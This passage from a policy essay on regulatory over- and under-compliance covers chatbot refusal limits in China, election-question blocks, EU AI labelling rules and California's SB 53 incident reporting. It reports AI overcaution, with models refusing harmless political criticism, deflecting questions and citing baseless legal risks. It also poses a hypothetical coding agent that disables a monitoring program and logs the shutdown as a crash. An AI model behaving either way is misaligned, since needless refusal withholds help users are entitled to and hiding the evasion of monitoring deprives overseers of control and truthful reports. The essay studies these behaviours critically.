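Those models also refused 42% of requests for criticism of a government that did not involve organising anybody. When the researchers asked them to classify such requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95% as involving no mobilisation. So most of the models could tell criticism from mobilisation but often refused anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may make models refuse broadly because a forbidden answer is worse for the developer than a needless refusal, though general safety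 training or the training data could also be responsible.

### A standard that counts both errors

The technical standard behind China's security assessment, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, is meant to limit needless refusals. It requires one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. In a sample of at least 300 from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and appears to keep both thresholds.

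A model that refused everything would score 100% on the forbidden questions but fail the other half of the test, where a model may refuse at most 15 of 300 harmless questions. A developer also could not pass by blocking every question about China, because the harmless questions have to cover the country's political system, history and ethnic groups.

Few rules penalise overcompliance, and the American duty to report suspicious payments does not. The Chinese limit on refusals works like the $300 charge for needless treatment in the example of the invented firm, but a developer that exceeds the limit risks failing its assessment instead of paying a charge.

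The available evidence suggests that models can at least roughly meet both limits. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on subjects that China censors, but only 2.5% of all pages in English and 2.7% in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. The comparison is loose because the standard uses different test questions.

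The limit on refusals also has gaps. It applies to a test before release, and developers can write the harmless questions themselves. After release, the regulator focuses on forbidden answers. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that companies had strengthened their filters against politically sensitive content. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

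A model can also avoid a question without refusing it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 23% of political answers in Chinese deflected the request, for example by pointing to official channels, compared with 2% in English. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it sometimes stated the government's position instead. If assessors don't count these answers as refusals, the limit gives developers a reason to prefer them. That would be a perverse substitution, because users would find it harder to notice that a model had withheld something.

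### Refusals that cite legal risk

GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the Wikipedia pages, less than a third of GPT-4.1's rate. Most of that improvement has little to do with politics, because almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the text's length, against about 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates were about 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Length may not have been the real reason in every case, since GPT-4.1 refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated many longer pages.

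The stated reasons for refusing changed more than the refusal rate. Refusals that cited defamation, copyright or classified information were far more common in GPT-5. It refused to repeat a page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations that followed those against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, because the allegations "could be defamatory". Some GPT refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying. Dai and colleagues doubt that Wikipedia text poses much legal danger to OpenAI. They use the term "collateral censorship" for when an intermediary suppresses lawful speech to avoid liability, which is a form of overcompliance.

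A model's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of why its developer trained it to refuse. The timing of changes is slightly better evidence. In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing to repeat two pages about abortion that it had previously repeated. That week, the Texas legislature passed a bill that lets people sue distributors of abortion pills. GPT-5's stated reason was dangerous medical detail, not the law, and OpenAI had announced no change. Two pages are too few to show whether the bill led to the refusals, even though GPT-4.1 also began refusing more abortion pages the following week.

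### Law, mistakes and embarrassment

Regulation is the most likely main cause of Chinese models' refusals on Chinese politics, but it explains Google's block poorly. Google applied the block in countries with no comparable law, and lifted it in the US once Gemini had become more accurate and Google had official data to use. Fear of wrong answers explains the block better.

Fear of embarrassment is hard to separate from that, because a wrong answer becomes embarrassing when somebody publishes it. The best evidence comes from Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, which blocked about 35% of AlgorithmWatch's election questions in August 2024. After the researchers reported errors to Microsoft, the share rose to about 80%. Most of the new blocks were on questions about voting procedures, which have official answers. Copilot sometimes blocked as few as 2% of questions about parties or candidates, where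 a false scandal could do real damage.

Companies may also fear politicians even when no specific law applies. Tech Policy Press reports that Trump threatened Meta's Mark Zuckerberg with jail over a politically neutral donation towards running the 2020 election. That threat gives every AI company a reason to be cautious about elections, but it doesn't show that such fear caused any particular refusal.

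### When declining is better than a wrong answer

Suppose a wrong answer harms a voter several times as much as a right one helps. Whether answering is worthwhile then depends on the size of that difference and on how often the chatbot misleads people. At an error rate of 20%, it helps four voters for each one it misleads, so answering is better than declining if the harm from a wrong answer is less than four times the benefit of a right one.

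| Test | Misleading answers | Answering is better if a wrong answer does less than |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini without its block, Brandenburg, 2024 | 60% | 0.7 times as much harm |
| Gemini without its block, Saxony and Thuringia, 2024 | 45% | 1.2 times |
| Six models in Spanish, June 2026 | 18% | 4.6 times |
| Six models in English, June 2026 | 12% | 7.3 times |

*The 2026 rows count answers that ISD rated outdated or inaccurate, but not incomplete ones.*

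Google's block was easy to defend in Germany in 2024, but the case is closer now. A wrong deadline can cause someone to miss their chance to vote, while a right answer may only save them a few minutes on an official website, so even a limit of 7.3 might be too low for questions about deadlines. Errors also remain common. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI services that still found inaccurate and outdated voting information in October.

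The calculation assumes that people who are refused an answer find it elsewhere. Some will give up, and others will ask a less accurate chatbot, such as Meta's, which answered only 61% of ISD's English questions accurately and completely. Some refusals also do harm directly, as when declining to name the winner of the 2020 election suggests that the result is in doubt. Declining to choose a candidate for someone does much less harm, yet McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots have been recommending candidates.

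A chatbot can also help people by sending them to a reliable source. When States United asked ChatGPT for the nearest polling place, which it could not know without an address, 88% of its answers mentioned the state's election website, compared with 34% for other questions. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that Isabel Linzer, an elections analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told reporters that linking to such sites is the best thing companies can do. Claude shows a banner beside its election answers that links to TurboVote, a non-partisan voter information service, and is useful even when the answer is wrong.

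## What the cases have in common, and what they predict for AI labels and incident reports

Google blocked election questions in countries where no law required it to. Most New York employers did not post an audit, although the law requiring one may have covered them. The table lists both with the other seven cases, and its fifth column rates how strong the evidence is that the rule caused the response.

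| Case | Hard to sort | Main response | How common | Evidence of cause | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame labels | Stray seeds in plain bread | Added sesame and declared it | 240 products | Fairly strong | People with the allergy |
| Bank reports | Laundering from honest payments | Reported on weak suspicion, closed accounts | 4.8 million reports a year, needless share unknown | Mixed for reports, moderate for closures | Honest customers |
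| GDPR, websites and apps | Which uses of data were lawful | Blocked Europe, left the app store | About a third of large US newspapers, up to a million apps | Good for newspapers, weak for app exits | European readers, app users |
| AI models in Europe | Whether training data was lawful | Delayed or withheld models | 11% of releases | Moderate | European users and developers |
| High-risk AI systems | Which uses count as high-risk | None yet | Unknown | None yet | Nobody yet |
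| New York hiring law | Whether a score outweighs human judgement | Decided the law did not apply | 18 of 391 employers posted an audit | Moderate | Job applicants |
| Therapy chatbots | Therapy from self-help | Blocked Illinois or changed the wording | A few known firms | Strong for Ash in Illinois | Users who lost the app |
| Claude Fable 5 | Users' nationality, then harmful code requests | Withdrew the model, then widened a filter | One firm, all its users | Strong | Programmers and security staff |
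| Political questions | Forbidden or wrong answers from good ones | Declined to answer | Google in many countries, most Chinese models | Weak for Google, moderate for China | Voters, users in China |

These cases are a biased sample of complicated rules. People noticed them because firms did something surprising, and a rule that firms simply follow rarely makes the news. The table can suggest why firms do too much or too little, but it can't show how often they do.

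### Why some firms did too much and others too little

Almost all these rules punish a firm for missing something but not for treating harmless things as covered. The clear exception is China's limit on chatbots' refusals. But one-sided penalties can't fully explain how firms respond, because New York's hiring law is as one-sided as the American duty to report suspicious payments, and employers did too little under it while banks probably did too much.

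The clearest difference between the two is whether anyone can catch a firm that does nothing. The police can check whether a bank reported a laundering scheme, but a job applicant can't tell whether a missing audit was required. Somebody also has to act on what they see. Anyone could check whether a website showed a cookie notice, yet about half of the top American websites showed European visitors none after the GDPR took effect.

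If a firm does expect trouble for missing something, its response depends on whether it has an easier option than careful sorting. Bakers could add flour and banks could file a form, which removed most of the legal risk at little cost. Labelling a system high-risk under the EU AI Act offers no such protection. A firm without a cheap, protected shortcut has to sort or leave, and it leaves if the market is worth less than the sorting would cost. That is why small-town American newspapers stopped serving European readers, while AI companies mostly waited for an answer and then launched.

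| If a firm does nothing, will anyone notice and act? | Is there a cheap shortcut that the law protects? | Is the market worth the cost of sorting? | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Ignore the rule, or decide that it does not apply |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Treat everything as covered |
| Yes | No | No | Withdraw, or relabel if the regulator accepts it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Sort carefully, often after a delay |

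Some cases don't fit this pattern. McDonald's, which is probably large enough to keep sesame out of its other products at low cost, did not add sesame to them to avoid having to do so. In most countries, Google's block on election questions did not protect it from any fine, which suggests that the risk of embarrassment can deter a firm as a fine does.

The scheme also comes from the nine cases it explains. With this many conditions and so few cases, somebody could probably build a different scheme that fits as well. A fairer test is to apply the original scheme to duties not used to build it.

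### Labels on AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on what their systems produce and give people a way to detect it. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must visibly label deep fakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, things or events and would wrongly seem authentic. Deployers must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

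The duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Jarovsky (2026) announced the end of this grace period in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, published the day it ended. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the maximum fines are the same as for most of the Act's other duties.

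Firms have to separate light edits from those that change what an image or text means. In the Commission's examples, removing a dust spot from a photograph, correcting its colours or translating a text needs no mark. A summary of an article needs one, as does removing a person from a photograph if that changes its meaning. An advertisement that puts a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is normally not a deep fake, but it becomes one if AI makes the car look better than it is.

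Over-labelling has happened before, though not because of this law. According to Meta's own account in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, the company began to label posts "Made with AI" in May 2024 and then found that the label also appeared on content with minor AI edits. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* cites tests by the photography site PetaPixel, in which using Photoshop's AI fill tool on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label. Meta relied on signals that editing software leaves in the file, which did not distinguish retouched photographs from AI-generated ones.

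Meta changed the label to "AI info". The new label no longer seemed to imply that photographers had faked their pictures, but viewers learned less from it, because it could mean that a speck had been removed or that the whole event was invented. More recently, Meta has said that advertisements with minor changes, such as resizing or colour correction, won't carry the label.

The same thing could happen under Article 50 without anyone behaving unreasonably. The maker of an editing tool can't easily tell whether a user is removing dust from a photograph or removing a person. An invisible mark costs the maker almost nothing, so it may well mark every edit. Suppose a social network then turns every mark into a visible label. If it receives a million photographs, of which 50,000 are deep fakes and 300,000 are lightly retouched with tools that mark everything, it will label 350,000 photographs,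 and 86% of those labels will be needless. Viewers would soon learn to ignore the label, as governments ignore the reports in the crying-wolf model.

Deployers have the opposite incentive, because a visible label can make readers trust them less. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) cites research in which readers' trust halved where AI content was involved. Advertisers want to avoid that loss of trust, and few will expect a regulator to look at one campaign among millions. Publishers can avoid the label by saying that an editor reviewed the text, which readers can't verify. The Commission says a superficial grammar check doesn't count, but only someone with access to the newsroom could tell whether the editor did more than that.

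For most advertisements that its AI tools have created or materially edited, Meta puts the label in a menu behind three dots. If the image shows a photorealistic AI-generated person, the label appears beside the word "Sponsored". In its guidelines, the Commission rejects information hidden under layers of menu options. An advertiser whose AI image makes its product look better than it is would therefore probably break the rule by relying on the label in that menu.

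The conditions therefore predict that toolmakers will add too many marks and that people who publish will add too few labels. The predictions below are for the end of 2027, and their cut-off figures are judgements.

| Prediction | Test | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Editing tools mark edits that need no mark | Remove dust spots from 200 photographs with popular AI tools, then run the tools' own detectors | Fewer than a quarter come back marked |
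| Advertisers leave most deep fakes unlabelled | Collect EU advertisements whose files carry an AI mark, have lawyers pick out the deep fakes, and look for a visible label | More than half show one at first sight |
| News sites rarely label text | Check the articles on 200 randomly chosen EU news sites | More than a fifth of the sites regularly label articles as AI-written |

The prediction about advertisers is the most likely to fail. A missing label is much easier to find than a missing audit in New York, because a regulator or a rival can check an advertisement for marks with a free detector. If authorities start making these checks routinely, doing nothing will no longer be the cheapest choice. The prediction about news sites is harder to interpret, because a site without labels may not be using AI, or may be reviewing everything properly. Only a regulator that asks for the review records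 could find out which is true.

### What signing the code gives a firm

A voluntary code of practice gives firms a recognised way to meet these duties. Under the code, providers of image, audio and video tools should mark output with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and offer a free detector. Deployers who sign commit to showing an EU icon or an equivalent label. ComplexDiscovery's *Europe's AI labeling rules arrive with a voluntary code* reports that one version of the icon means fully AI-generated and another means partially AI-modified, a distinction that Meta's label lost.

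According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026), a law firm's summary, authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce fines for those that do. Firms that don't sign can expect more questions. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, so it offers only a partial safe harbour.

The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, and its list now has 95 for marking and 192 for visible labels. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all signed the marking section. But 192 is tiny compared with the number of deployers. PPC Land reports that more than eight million advertisers were using at least one of Meta's AI tools early in 2026.

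When Meta signed, it warned that too many different labels could end up "overwhelming people". Meta has an interest in lighter rules, but its own experience in 2024 supports this warning.

### Reports of serious AI incidents

California's law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law lists four kinds of incident:

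- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident in which, for example, a model helps to make a biological weapon.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
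- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Three of these require harm that has already happened. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The theft of a model's weights therefore doesn't trigger the duty if it has not yet hurt anybody. Because the thresholds are so high, developers will seldom be unsure whether an event of these three kinds counts.

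Deception is much harder to judge. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to free up computing power, and the agent shuts down a monitoring program and records the shutdown as a crash. One engineer might call this deception and evidence of a higher catastrophic risk, while another might call it a clumsy shortcut with a badly written log entry.

The penalties look like those for banks. A large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Smaller developers must also report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them. The law sets no penalty for a needless report, and it exempts reports from public records requests. On this basis alone, one would expect developers to file defensively.

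Two things could instead discourage companies from reporting. Incidents of deception happen inside a company, so outsiders seldom learn of one that it conceals. A report can also harm the company even though it is confidential, because California may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences a report will have. A developer could reasonably fear severe ones after the government's order on Fable 5, which followed a report of one gap in a filter.

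Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that the agent's shutdown counts as a critical incident, and a 20% chance that the state finds out if it says nothing. Its expected penalty for staying silent is at most 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $100,000. A report costs $30,000 in engineers' and lawyers' time, so the developer files it. But if there is also a 5% chance that the report reaches Washington and delays a product, at a cost of $10 million, reporting costs $530,000 on average, and the developer stays silent.

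An earlier version of the bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. Under that maximum, the expected penalty for not reporting would be up to $1 million, and the developer would report despite the risk of a delay.

The law also makes silence riskier by protecting employees who work on these risks if they tell the state attorney general about a violation, and by requiring large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Even if these measures raised the chance of discovery in the example from 20% to 100%, the expected penalty would be only $500,000, slightly less than the cost of reporting.

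So the prediction is that California will receive too few reports of deception, not too many. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A low number would prove little, because there may have been few incidents. It would be better to compare the summaries with incidents that become public in other ways, through employees, outside evaluators or the companies' own publications. The prediction is wrong if, by the end of 2028, the state has counted more cases of deception than these other sources have revealed. It is also wrong if the few developers the law covers file hundreds of reports a year, since that would look like the banks' over-reporting.

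The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a broader duty, under which providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and faster for a death. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as discrimination by a hiring tool. In practice, this duty cannot apply until the high-risk rules start. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

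Visibility should matter here too. If a medical device injures a patient, the hospital and the family will know, so a provider that keeps quiet takes a large risk. A rejected job applicant rarely learns that software marked them down. In the first two years, reports of physical harm should therefore outnumber reports of breached rights by at least five to one, even though many of the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, mainly threaten people's rights. This prediction fails if the authorities publish a more even split, or if providers file defensively and report every complaint of unfair treatment.

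### Which remedies fit which duty

The two duties seem likely to fail in different ways, so the same remedy won't suit both.

| Remedy | Can backfire when | AI labels | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges or limits for false positives | Leaving the market is cheaper than sorting | Useful for toolmakers and platforms | Harmful, because they would discourage reporting |
| Legal protection for careful sorting | Firms distrust it, or it protects the wrong behaviour | Partly in place, through the code | Probably the most useful |
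| Clearer thresholds | Firms settle just inside the limit | Largely in place, through the guidelines | Useful for deception |
| Quick answers from regulators | Informal advice hardens into a duty | Only as published examples | Cheap, because few developers are involved |

A charge for false positives directly addresses one-sided penalties, but the invented firm in the first section responded to one by withdrawing its products. China's limit on refusals avoids this problem because leaving the Chinese market is a poor option for a Chinese developer. A similar limit could work for labels. A regulator could give a platform a set of lightly edited photographs and allow it to label no more than 5% of them. The Commission's guidelines already require detectors to distinguish AI content from other content reliably, so this test would be a modest extension. It should use photographs the platform hasn't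 seen, since Chinese developers can write their own harmless questions.

Legal protection helps only if it covers the behaviour lawmakers want, and the safe harbour for added sesame does not. The EU's code mostly protects a firm's choice of marking technology. It seems to do less for an advertiser who honestly misjudges whether an edit was minor, which is the question firms will find hardest. Regulators would help more by promising to accept a reasonable written assessment, or by letting the advertiser correct the mistake before any fine, as the AI Act does for providers who misclassify a system.

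The best argument against relying on clearer thresholds as a remedy comes from a simulation. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) compared a vague rule with a machine-readable one in simulated markets of 80 firms over 240 rounds. Each firm chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule required to openly breaking it. Firms learned by trial and error which strategies paid, and copied profitable rivals.

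| Design | Firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rule | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Clear rule | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Clear rule, regularly updated | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Clear rule, with random audits and outcome checks | 38.0% | 0.177 |

With the clear rule, more firms settled just inside the limit and harm rose by about 15%. Open violations also rose, from 22.3% to 27.1%. Regular updates helped only a little. The last design used the same number of audits or fewer, but made them less predictable and added checks when there were signs of actual harm. Harm fell back to about its level under the vague rule. The checks reduced harm more than the random element did, since harm rose to 0.197 when He removed the checks and to 0.179 when he removed the random element.

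These firms are simulated, and the result depends heavily on He's assumptions. When He made only the regulator's measurements more precise, harm was 0.179, hardly more than with the vague rule. Most of the increase came from other changes made along with clarity, such as firms copying each other faster. The model also treats overcompliance as the least harmful strategy. That makes sense for fire risk or pollution, where extra care benefits the neighbours, but not for bread with added sesame or a filter that blocks harmless requests. The simulation is therefore a useful warning about limits that firms can gradually approach, but it tells us little about rules whose main harm is false positives.

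Both kinds of problem arise with labels. A list of permitted edits lets an advertiser combine several of them until the product looks much better than it is. To guard against this, the Commission's guidelines also include an outcome check on whether the result would mislead the audience about the product. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries has no such check. On the most natural reading, if a criminal used a model's help to make a chemical weapon and seriously injured 40 people, the developer would not have to report it. A lower threshold would add little work, because such events are rare and easy to recognise. For deception, a list of examples would help more than a numerical threshold.

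Quick answers from regulators have the best record of reducing needless work at low cost, as calls to Britain's data-breach line showed, whereas slow ones delayed Meta's training plans. But firms may treat an informal answer as law, as American banks did with the advice on follow-up reports. Regulators can reduce this risk by publishing their answers with an expiry date. Europe has far too many deployers to advise one by one, so regulators there have to rely mostly on published examples. California has so few developers that an official could discuss each doubtful incident by phone.

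A developer will make that call only if it is safe to do so. SB 53 doesn't bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it. California could offer that protection for incidents that a developer reports promptly and honestly, but it can't bind the federal government, whose order took Fable 5 offline.
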